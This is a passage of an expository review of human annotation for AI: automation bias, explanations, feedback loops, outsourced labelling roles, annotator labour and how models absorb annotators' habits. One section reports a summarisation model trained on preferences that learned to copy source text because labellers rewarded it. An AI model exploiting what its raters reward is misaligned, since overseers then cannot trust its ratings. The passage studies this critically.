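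Expertise only partly protects people from following a model's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Real products may have a different error rate, so the experiment shows how strongly wrong suggestions can influence radiologists, but not how often this harms patients.

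### When suggestions help

Other comparisons have found clear benefits. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), a small study of labelling opinions in text, suggestions from a language model reduced the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. In *AIANO* (2026), 15 participants searched documents for relevant passages. With an AI-assisted tool, their median time fell from ten minutes to six, and their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.787 to 0.860, mostly because they missed fewer passages. Some of the improvement may come from a better interface, since they used a different program for the unaided task. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports that staff extracted details from clinical trial plans faster and more accurately with AI assistance.

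In all of these tasks, the evidence was in the text in front of the person. Checking a suggested passage or figure takes less effort than finding it, and a wrong one is fairly easy to reject. Suggestions especially help people avoid omissions, which are common when they must search long documents or choose among many labels. But someone deciding whether a quote expresses "resilience" can check the suggestion only against their own reading, which the suggestion has already influenced.

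People also need enough knowledge to recognise a mistake. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. Specialists working with the model usually caught them, and together they made fewer errors overall. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than unaided students or the model alone, so they must have rejected at least some of its mistakes.

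*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar divide. Nine of the studies it collected reported automation bias and four did not. All four gave experts a task that resembled their own work, while five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly. This can't be the whole explanation, since Dratsch's radiologists were doing a familiar task, but it is a reason not to apply results from online workers directly to hospitals.

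### Explanations for the reviewer

One remedy is to show reviewers why the model gave its answer. The filter might highlight the words that raised a comment's score, or a language model might write out its reasons. A good explanation can reveal that the model reacted to the wrong thing. But a reviewer who cannot check the reasoning may take a fluent argument as further evidence for a wrong answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking whether they are accurate or logical. It proposes showing explanations that support the model's answer only when a user's trust is low, so that they reduce needless rejection of the answer instead of adding to excessive trust.

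How an interface presents reasons can make a large difference to whether people catch a model's mistake. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law each post broke. One assistant highlighted a single law and gave a short rationale. Another listed arguments for and against several laws without choosing one. Each participant with an assistant received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on another. When the help was misleading, 46% of those given the single suggestion still chose the right law, compared with 74% of those given the pros and cons, even though the second assistant gave stronger arguments for the wrong law.

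When the assistant was correct, the single suggestion led to slightly more correct reports than the pros and cons (86.7% against 82.0%), though the difference could be due to chance. It was also faster, with a median of 204 seconds against 236. If these percentages hold, the better choice depends on how often the assistant is right. When it is right 70% of the time, the single suggestion leads to about 74% correct reports and the pros and cons to about 80%. The single suggestion comes out slightly ahead only when the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. A site could therefore show the pros and cons only when the model is unsure.

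Explanations don't always increase reliance on wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. These gains are modest, but there was no measurable loss in people's ability to override wrong advice. The results don't contradict those of Sekwenz and colleagues, because this study compared advice with and without explanations, while theirs compared two ways of presenting reasons.

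To reduce anchoring on a model's answer, *Double Triangle Annotation* instead shows reviewers two conflicting machine outputs, so they have no single suggestion to accept. This should prompt them to compare the answers, but it doesn't help when both models make the same mistake.

### When accepted errors become training data

Many systems retrain on corrections from their users, as the news site does when a moderator restores a comment. Andersen and Maalej suggest retraining on a schedule, perhaps daily or whenever enough new labels have accumulated. They warn that too much correcting can distract people from the work they use the software for.

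User corrections are also a skewed sample of the model's mistakes. Readers of the news site can report an abusive comment that the filter missed, but they can't see a harmless one that it hid. If the engineers retrain mainly on reader reports, the filter will probably become stricter whether or not it was too lenient. Treating every uncorrected answer as confirmed would make matters worse, since most users who leave an answer alone haven't checked it.

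*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes what happens when a model's own answers enter its training data. Training starts with human-labelled examples. In each later round, the engineers add new examples, some labelled by humans and some by the current model, then retrain on all the data. In the study's experiments, this improved accuracy but increased bias.

A bias can grow when a site adds a filter's own labels to its training data. Suppose people consider a certain phrase toxic in 60% of the comments that contain it, and the filter can't tell which ones. "Toxic" is always the likelier label, so the filter applies it every time. The site now adds 500 comments with the phrase to its training data, of which people label 100 from scratch and the filter labels 400. People label 60 of theirs "toxic" and the filter labels all 400 of its comments "toxic", so 460 of the 500 new comments, or 92%,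 carry that label.

Review would reduce the distortion but might not remove it. About 160 of the filter's 400 labels are wrong. If annotators catch 31% of them, the rate Beck and colleagues found for errors that depended on the rules, they correct about 50 and leave 110. The new batch is then 82% toxic, still far above the true 60%. It also looks more trustworthy than raw machine output because a person has approved every label.

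The approved labels can also distort measurements of the model's performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and got an average F1 of 0.47. The same output got 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, because the suggestions had influenced those labels. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and describe a wider shift towards using people to verify model output. They fear a cycle in which models train on data that earlier versions helped to validate, leaving little room for a dissenting human view.

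A model can also make its future training data misleading, even when every label is accurate. Suppose a hospital's model correctly marks a group of patients as high-risk. Doctors treat them early and most recover, so the records now show good outcomes, and a model retrained on those records may score such patients as low-risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeated updating like this can worsen performance even while the methods for fitting the model improve. The remedy is to record which patients received treatment because of the model's score, since the outcomes are already correct and rechecking them wouldn't help.

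### Blind audits and hidden first judgements

A site can estimate how many of the model's errors reviewers are accepting by running a blind audit, in which someone labels a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include cases where the model's confidence was high. In the earlier example, the 8,000 cases that the model kept contained 400 errors, so a random 400 of them would contain about 20. If reviewers who see the model's answers change only four labels in a similar sample, they are probably missing most of its errors. The blind annotator will make mistakes too, so somebody has to examine the disagreements before counting them as model errors.

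Another method is to hide the model's answer until the person has recorded a first judgement, then reveal it and allow a change. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts by attributes of the speaker, used this method to keep the first judgements independent. Its annotators' original labels were usually right but incomplete. In a subset chosen for disagreement, they had found only about half of the cases for many labels, and comparing their labels with the model's helped reveal the omissions. The method loses most of the time saving, because the person does the whole task before getting any help. But if someone else supplies the correct answers, the first judgements show how accurate people are on their own, which is information that learning to defer requires.

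In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students with no medical training look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a classifier, 28 days apart. In the assisted session, the students gave a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's. Measured against the labels in the public repository that supplied the X-rays, accuracy rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with assistance. The first diagnoses in the assisted session were also 60.4% correct, so the gain came from seeing the classifier's answer. After seeing it, students corrected 184 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 59 right ones.

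But the classifier had learned from the repository's labels, so a radiologist and two trainees graded the X-rays again without seeing those labels or the answers from the classifier and the students. They judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate. On the other 27, the students were 78.4% accurate alone and 80.8% accurate with help, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Counting all the indeterminate X-rays as healthy, or all as diseased, didn't produce a significant gain either. Measured against the repository's labels, accuracy had improved by 7.7 percentage points on the indeterminate X-rays and 2.5 on the clear ones, so much of the apparent benefit came from students adopting the repository's answer on X-rays that the experts judged indeterminate.

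The estimate of how many wrong suggestions students accepted also depended on which labels were used as the reference. Students' final diagnosis matched the classifier's in about 52% of the cases the classifier got wrong according to the repository's labels, and in about 35% of those it got wrong according to the panel's, counting only the clear X-rays. Not all of this agreement is anchoring, because some students would have made the same mistake alone. The panel is also not necessarily closer to the truth than the repository, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the difficult cases.

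A blind check removes only the model's influence, so in a single-annotator loop somebody other than the annotator has to carry it out.

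## Who takes part in the loop, and what does each control?

A blind check improves a model only if somebody has the authority to act on its results. Suppose the news site's auditor discovers that the filter hides sarcastic comments because the annotator labelled similar ones as toxic. The auditor can report this, but only the editors can change the guidelines, and only the engineers can retrain the model. If the site has outsourced its labelling, the annotator may work for a company in another country and never hear about the problem.

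### Nine roles

The table shows who usually does what in an outsourced project. One person often has several roles. At a small site, an editor might be the requester, write the guidelines and review the labels. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects. Nine had both managed annotators and labelled data themselves.

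| Party | What it decides | What it sees of the others' work | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The purpose, the budget and which labels to accept | Finished labels and quality reports, but few of the annotators' doubts | The task, the guidelines and the vendor |
| Model developer | Which labels to train on and how to combine them | Labels and the model's errors | The training data and the model |
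| Guideline author | What each label means | The questions that reach them | The rules, if the requester agrees |
| Labour intermediary | Who gets the work, on what terms, and who checks it | The client's instructions and all the labels, but often little about the product | Staffing, pay and procedures |
| Team leader or reviewer | Whether a label passes, and which questions to send up | The team's labels and questions | Individual labels |
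| Annotator | The label for each example | The example and the instructions | Their own labels |
| Domain expert | Difficult cases, or the reference answers used to check other people | The cases somebody sends them | Disputed labels and sometimes the guidelines |
| End user | Whether to accept, correct or report the model's output | The output | Later versions, if developers retrain on corrections |
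| Affected people who never use the model | Usually nothing | Often not even that a model was involved | Very little, except through complaints, publicity or the law |

*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) notes that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most of the categories and instructions. The people who apply them may not know what the labels are for. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) reports on 2019 fieldwork at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. On one project, workers in Sofia outlined the damage in photographs of cars. The company's founder believed the client was developing an app for reporting damage to insurers. Ali, who briefed the annotators, answered their questions and reviewed their work every day, did not know the purpose. The purpose might well affect the labels, since an insurer may care about a faint scratch that a breakdown service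 would ignore.

Annotators sometimes have a say in the labeling rules. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a project that rated how texts treat the people and topics they mention, researchers hired four temporary workers through a staffing agency and paid them $15 an hour for roughly 20 hours a week over eight weeks. In group sessions, the annotators and researchers refined the definitions and worked through difficult examples.

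Annotators who can choose the categories may still have limited control when a client is judging the result. In Buenos Aires, a prospective client asked a labelling team to count the vehicles entering a gas station and let the team choose the categories. Several companies were labelling data for the client, which planned to give the contract to the best, so a team that chose the wrong categories might lose it. The team settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car. Several members worried that they didn't know what the client expected, and the quality analyst described trying to guess what it would value.

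### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

An annotator's job also depends on the stage at which they join. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, studied people who do small online tasks for AI companies, mostly in France. They drew on 908 survey responses, interviews, and the publicity material of the platforms that sell this labour. They distinguish three functions:

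- Trainers prepare data for a model to learn from. Some recorded several ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather. Others circled tomatoes in photographs of salads. One of them worked out that this was for a nutrition app, while another had no idea why anyone would want it.
- Verifiers check the output of a working model. A woman identified as J. spent six months listening to requests that people had made to a virtual assistant. She corrected the automatic transcripts and tagged noises that might explain the mistakes.
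- Imitators do a task in place of the software, sometimes without the customer knowing. The founders of Julie Desk, an assistant that schedules meetings by email, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had an algorithm.

The same work can serve more than one function. Julie Desk's founders built their software from patterns they found in the requests they had answered. The software then handled 80% of the work correctly and people corrected the other 20%, but a person still approved every reply. J.'s corrections both checked the assistant and provided material for improving it. Google Duplex, which telephones restaurants to make reservations, relied on people for up to a quarter of its calls as of May 2019, and Tubaro and colleagues describe this as a way to train it gradually. If nobody used a hidden worker's answers to improve the model, that worker would be an imitator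 but not part of a learning loop.

### One disputed label

Suppose the news site hires a labelling company, and one of its annotators reaches the comment "another triumph for our genius mayor". The guidelines prohibit insults but don't cover sarcasm, so the annotator can either guess or ask.

A reviewer in Buenos Aires described how a question usually moves up. If the reviewer can't answer it, they ask the team leader, who asks the quality analysts, who ask the client's contact person. The client has the final say. For the news site, an editor could settle the question and add a sentence about sarcasm to the guidelines. But anyone along the way can answer from their own judgement, and then the editor never learns that the rule was unclear. At both companies, people took doubts to their superiors more often than they discussed them with one another. Nobody recorded who had made each decision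 or why, so an engineer who later found a strange pattern in the labels would struggle to trace its cause.

Often nobody asks any questions. On another project, a client had workers in Sofia sort faces by sex, age and ethnicity, with seven options for ethnicity: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. About 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, which had no category of its own. Ali said nobody had asked him about this project, and the annotators told the researchers that the labels were straightforward. A requester who takes a lack of questions as evidence that the guidelines are clear could therefore be badly mistaken.

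If the annotator guesses and the site rejects the answer, the contract determines who loses money. The company in Buenos Aires paid a regular salary equivalent to $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum at the time. The company in Sofia paid most workers per picture or per annotation. On crowdwork platforms, a requester may refuse to pay for rejected work, and Munir and colleagues report that this leads people to suppress their own interpretation and guess what the requester wants.

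Whether the annotator deserves to lose the money depends on what went wrong. Harvey and colleagues distinguish errors, where an annotator didn't follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions don't settle the answer, and impossibility, where the example contains too little information. More training may fix an error, but ambiguity calls for better guidelines. They cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers often treated all disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If managers did this in the mayor's case, the annotator would lose pay because of an omission in the site's guidelines, and the next annotator would face the same problem.

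A second annotator might have exposed the ambiguity before the site accepted the label, but a tight budget can be enough to produce a single-annotator loop. On the gas station project, each annotator counted one kind of vehicle because this was faster. The quality analyst asked how the company could check the counts with only one person on each category and too few reviewers, and said the client would not accept the cost of cross-checking.

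If the filter learns to treat the comment as toxic, it may hide other jokes about the mayor, and readers will see a more respectful debate than the one that took place. If it learns to accept all sarcasm, it may let through mockery of a grieving family. The family might never visit the site, and they have no place in the chain from the annotator to the client.

### Society-in-the-loop

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that putting a person or a group of experts in the loop isn't enough when a system affects people whose interests conflict. A pilot supervising an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares. But the millions of people affected by a news-selection algorithm disagree about what it should do, so no single supervisor can serve a goal they all share.

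Rahwan defines society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract, an agreement among the people a system affects about how it may treat them. They have to settle how to trade one value against another, such as privacy against security, and who receives the benefits and who bears the harms. If driverless cars give too much priority to their passengers, who own them or pay for the ride, pedestrians may face more danger. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

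The news site has a smaller version of this problem. A strict filter might protect people from abuse and please advertisers, but it would also silence some legitimate critics. Annotators couldn't resolve this conflict by following the guidelines perfectly, because the guidelines already favour one side. The filter's accuracy wouldn't reveal the conflict either, since it measures agreement with labels that follow those guidelines.

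The idea is difficult to put into practice because, as Rahwan points out, lawyers and ethicists can't always state their expectations in a form that engineers can build, and engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms that others can judge. One attempt to address this is a public survey about moral dilemmas for driverless cars, which had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. It can show what respondents prefer, but it doesn't determine how much weight a pedestrian's safety should have, and it gives pedestrians no power over manufacturers. You et al. propose something narrower, a community that supports the annotators and forms a separate party to the loop.

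### The workforce in 2026

For two decades, the best-known source of annotators was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where requesters posted small tasks for approved workers. It opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to Kauffman (2026) in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Kauffman began working there in 2015 after a serious illness and came to rely on it as a full-time job. Other workers included single parents, carers and people with disabilities who needed flexible work. Amazon closed the marketplace on September 30, 2026. The company said only that the decision followed an assessment, in a notice quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

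This kind of work was cheap for the buyer. In 2020, Tubaro and colleagues put the price at one or two cents for categorising an image, less than ten cents for drawing a box around an object, and a few dollars for separating every pixel of an image into objects. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, records complaints about low pay, unpaid training and unclear standards of evaluation.

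Managed vendors, such as the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, recruit and supervise the annotators themselves. In 2019, the Buenos Aires office employed around 200 people, while the Sofia company had three salaried employees and a pool of about 60 freelancers. On large projects, some vendors pass part of the work to other companies.

A newer part of the market hires professionals. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. At that rate, an attorney would earn Mercor's daily average in 20 minutes, so the highest advertised rates are a poor guide to what most contractors receive. Bianet's *Humans in the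 machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Much of the demand comes from tasks that software can't mark. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or advertisement is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took such a job with Mercor. Katya's project had several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and lists of what made those answers good. Managers referred to the company whose model they were training only as "the client", and Katya knew as little about it as the annotators in Sofia had. The pay was good, but the project stopped two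 days after Katya started, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation.

Models now do much of the routine labelling. In the GitHub toxicity project, for example, people reviewed only a small fraction of the language model's judgements. Researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people, though the errors were often harder to explain. Tubaro and colleagues predicted that automation would change the demand for human data work without ending it. So far this seems right, but the new work may not go to the same people, because someone who sorted product photographs at home between caring duties is unlikely to qualify for a job that requires a law degree.

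The figures for Mechanical Turk and Mercor can't show whether the workforce has grown or shrunk, because the Mechanical Turk figure counts everyone who had signed up, including people who may have done very little, while the Mercor figure counts contractors the company was paying.

### Who counts as an expert?

A high hourly rate for attorneys implies that a credential makes someone a better annotator. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees mostly agreed and regarded experts as the gold standard, although they often lacked the money or time to use any. Practice at the task is another kind of expertise. One interviewee remarked that people's understanding of a concept changes as they label, which suggests that a newly hired expert may apply the concept differently after a thousand examples.

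Munir and colleagues argue that the field relies too much on formal qualifications and neglects lived experience. They describe research in which academic and clinical experts often overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities could understand simplified texts. The intended readers are better judges of this, because the question is whether they understand the texts. Lived experience is less useful for reading a knee X-ray, because people don't learn to recognise arthritis in an image by having it.

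The dispute is harder to settle when a label depends on both context and judgement. Munir and colleagues describe a study by Patton and colleagues that compared how students and community members annotated Twitter posts from vulnerable populations in Chicago. The community members labelled more posts as aggressive, which Munir and colleagues attribute to a wish to protect their own communities. Munir and colleagues also say that the students consistently underestimated aggression, which assumes that the community members' labels were correct. The comparison shows that the choice of annotators changes the labels, but we would need evidence of what happened after the posts to know which group was better at recognising real threats.

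Knowing the neighbourhood helps an annotator interpret a post, but they also need to know who will act on the label. If the model alerts outreach workers who try to calm conflicts, missing a threat may be worse than a needless visit. If it alerts the police, a harmless post labelled as aggressive could bring trouble to the people the annotators wanted to protect.

Motivation can be difficult to separate from expertise. Munir and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found a 1.9-fold advantage in accuracy over paid crowdworkers on specialised tasks. Munir and colleagues credit this advantage in one place to volunteers who cared about the work, and in another to people with direct lived experience. If the same people had both the motivation and the experience, the comparison can't show which one produced the better labels. A fairer test would pay people with and without the relevant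 experience the same amount to label the same examples.

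## What does a model learn when one person or a few supply the labels?

A model can learn an annotator's consistent mistakes, however qualified the annotator is. The news site's filter, for example, learned to treat sarcasm as abuse because its annotator did. Random mistakes usually do much less harm.

### A mistake the labels can't reveal

Suppose the news site's annotator labels 1,000 comments and marks 100 as toxic. All 100 contain the same dialect word, which the annotator takes for an insult, and no other comment contains it. Readers who speak the dialect find 80 of the 100 harmless. They agree with the annotator about the other 20 and the 900 accepted comments.

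The engineers train a filter on most of these labels, and it learns to hide any comment with the word. It scores 100% on the labels they held back for testing, because the annotator applied the same rule there. It matches the readers' judgement on 920 of the 1,000 comments, or 92%. Even 92% overstates how well the filter works for people who use the word. All 80 mistakes are on their comments, and it handles only 20 of their 100 correctly.

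Another annotator might also make 80 mistakes, but at random. Nothing in the comments predicts these mistakes, so a model with enough examples will mostly learn the correct rule. It will then disagree with about 8% of the annotator's test labels, the ones the annotator got wrong.

| The annotator's 80 mistakes | Filter's score on the annotator's own test labels | Filter's score against the readers |
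|---|---|---|
| All on comments with the dialect word | 100% | 92% |
| Scattered at random | About 92% | Close to 100% |

A site that looked only at the first column of scores would choose the worse filter.

For a comment x, f(x) is the filter's answer, a(x) is the annotator's label and y(x) is the readers' judgement. The site can measure P(f(x) ≠ a(x)), how often the filter disagrees with the annotator, but it wants to know P(f(x) ≠ y(x)), how often the filter disagrees with the readers. The gap between the two can be as large as the annotator's own error rate, P(a(x) ≠ y(x)), which the labels don't show. If the word were an insult, the annotator would have produced the same 1,000 labels, so no analysis of those labels alone can distinguish the two cases. Buying more labels from the same person doesn't help either, because the labels for 10,000 similar comments would include about 800 mistakes.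 Uncertainty sampling and deferral would also miss the problem, because the filter's confidence is high for comments containing the word.

Something similar happened with real data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. It matched the dataset's labels on 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of tweets in white-aligned English. Yet it wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive African American English tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned ones. The 94.3% and 46.3% figures can both be true only if the crowdworkers had labelled nearly nine in ten of the African American English tweets as offensive, which left few inoffensive ones for the classifier to get wrong.

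Part of the problem lay in how annotators read the tweets. Sap and colleagues gave 1,351 tweets to new annotators and told some of them each tweet's likely dialect. For tweets in African American English, annotators who were told the dialect said the tweet could offend someone in 33.1% of their answers, compared with 42.5% for those who weren't told. Some may have answered this way only to avoid seeming prejudiced. At least three people had labelled each tweet in the original dataset, so this was a shared error, and another annotator from the same pool might well have repeated it.

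Experts can also be individually consistent but disagree with one another. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model on the ratings of each of 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow, who had all graded the same 60 cases from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a different dataset. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.255 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

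Two of the models that best reproduced their own consultants' ratings had an agreement of only 0.27 with each other. One of those consultants had put 3.3% of the cases in the middle category, and the other had put 36.7% there. The training set was very small, at sixty cases, which probably explains some of the disagreement. But a hospital that had asked only one of these consultants to rate the cases would have seen a fairly good test score and no sign that a model trained on a colleague's ratings would grade the same patients differently.

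### Three tests on language datasets

Annotators can influence a dataset more when they write the examples as well as the answers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used BERT, a standard language model of the time, to examine three datasets that crowdworkers had written.

| Dataset | What the workers wrote | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without worker's identity | Accuracy with it |
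|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice questions based on a scientific fact | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions that need everyday knowledge | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | Sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The last two columns show the results of the first test, in which Geva and colleagues added the worker's identifier to every example and retrained the model. Knowing who wrote a science question shouldn't help anyone answer it, unless the writer has habits that reveal the answer, such as making the correct option the longest. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

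Even without the identifier, a model may be able to tell from the text who wrote it. In the second test, BERT had to classify each example as the work of one of the dataset's five most productive workers or of someone else. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1. Scores for the top workers were between 0.76 and 0.91 in CommonsenseQA, but all below 0.5 in MNLI.

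In the third test, Geva and colleagues checked whether a model still does well on examples from people whose work it was not trained on. They removed some workers' examples from the training data, tested the model on those examples, and compared the result with that from a random split of the same size. They did this for each of the five most productive workers and for five groups of five less productive ones.

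In OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by between 12.4 and 23.3 points. The largest drop came from a group that had written only 0.8% of the questions, or about 44, so its exact size is unreliable. Holding out the person who had written 24% of the questions lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. A large share of the data is therefore a reason to check someone's influence, but it doesn't predict how well a model will do without them. In CommonsenseQA, results for the groups ranged from a drop of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, and varied a lot between repeated runs. In MNLI, they ranged from a drop of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

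A drop in accuracy on new people's questions might only mean that they wrote harder ones. To check this, Geva and colleagues took each of the top five workers in turn and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples from the test data into training. They removed the same number of other training examples to keep the set the same size. If the questions were only harder, adding a few from the same writer shouldn't help much. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all five workers, which suggests that the model had done worse because it hadn't learned the writer's habits.

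In MNLI, the same change had only a marginal effect, so differences between its workers probably reflect how hard their examples are. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI is more robust because it is much larger and depends less on a few people. Its most productive worker wrote 9.6% of the tested examples.

These results are from 2019, and BERT is far weaker than current models. They also come from annotators who wrote whole sentences. The news site's annotator only labels readers' comments, so the filter can't learn that person's phrasing, but it can learn which words the person reacts to.

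### Shortcuts that pass into the model

Some habits come from saving effort. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowdworkers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225 questions. They recorded how long each person took and what they typed, and looked for signs of shortcuts, such as copying text from the passage, listing the correct option first, or taking the answer from the passage's first or last sentence. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer.

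The shortcuts made questions easier to answer without reading the passage properly. Malaviya and colleagues tested models that saw only part of the material, such as the question and options without the passage. These models generally did better on questions from the workers who relied most on shortcuts. A model trained on such questions can get the right answers without learning to read the passage.

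Malaviya and colleagues tested how this affected training. For each of seven measures, they trained some models on questions from the third of workers who scored highest and others on the same number of questions from random workers. For five of the measures, including copying and time spent, the models trained on the high scorers' questions were 3 to 3.5 points less accurate on everyone else's questions. For the other two, accuracy hardly differed.

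Some of that loss may arise because the test questions are probably harder when the heaviest users of shortcuts are all in the training set, leaving questions from more careful writers for testing. The comparison also gives little evidence that unfamiliar annotators are a problem in themselves. For the copying measure, a model trained on random workers and tested on different ones scored 86.9%, while one trained on a random mix of everyone's questions scored 87.5%. Malaviya and colleagues say they replicated Geva's finding, but these differences are much smaller than those in OpenBookQA.

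Models can also learn shortcuts from ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarise texts using 60,000 human comparisons, in which a labeller picked the best of four summaries. The resulting models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

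One explanation is that copying is a safe way to be accurate. The guidelines told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When the researchers read 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 and 29 accurate. This doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copies to human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers had been checking mainly for copied text, because that is much quicker than checking facts. They call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it, because high ratings then show only that the model has learned what those labellers reward.

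### Evidence from newer language models

Annotators' personal habits are easy to detect in their labels and explanations. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. The researchers removed as much of the sentences' content as they could, then trained a simple classifier to tell the annotators apart. It identified the right annotator about 57% of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Someone who spot-checks labels one by one could easily miss a habit that a model could learn from thousands of them.

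Chen and colleagues also trained a separate add-on for a language model to imitate each annotator, which worked better than putting 50 of that annotator's answers in a prompt. This shows that a model can learn a person's habits when it is trained to imitate them, but not how much of those habits it picks up when it is trained to do the task.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, provides some fairly reassuring evidence that models can predict the choices of people who didn't label their training data. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models (which learn to score outputs from people's ratings) on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose ratings they had trained on. This loss of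 about three points is much smaller than the losses in OpenBookQA.

But the new labellers were fairly similar to the old ones. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. All five groups had passed the same selection, so if the researchers had a blind spot, labellers in every group were likely to share it.

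Dialect is one area where such a blind spot might appear. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in mainstream English and on the same pairs after a program had rewritten them in African American Language, in *Rejected Dialects*. All 17 were less accurate on the rewritten text, by four percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. In one case, a model gave the higher score to refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN when the request was in mainstream English, but to revealing it when the request was in dialect.

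Awkward rewriting may explain part of this. Mire and colleagues also had the models score social media posts and transcribed speech in African American Language, and mainstream versions of the same texts written by people. Eleven of the 17 models gave the dialect versions a higher average score, although these texts had no prompt, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Little public information exists about who labels most preference data, so nobody can say whether the lower accuracy comes from a few annotators, many annotators, or the underlying language models.

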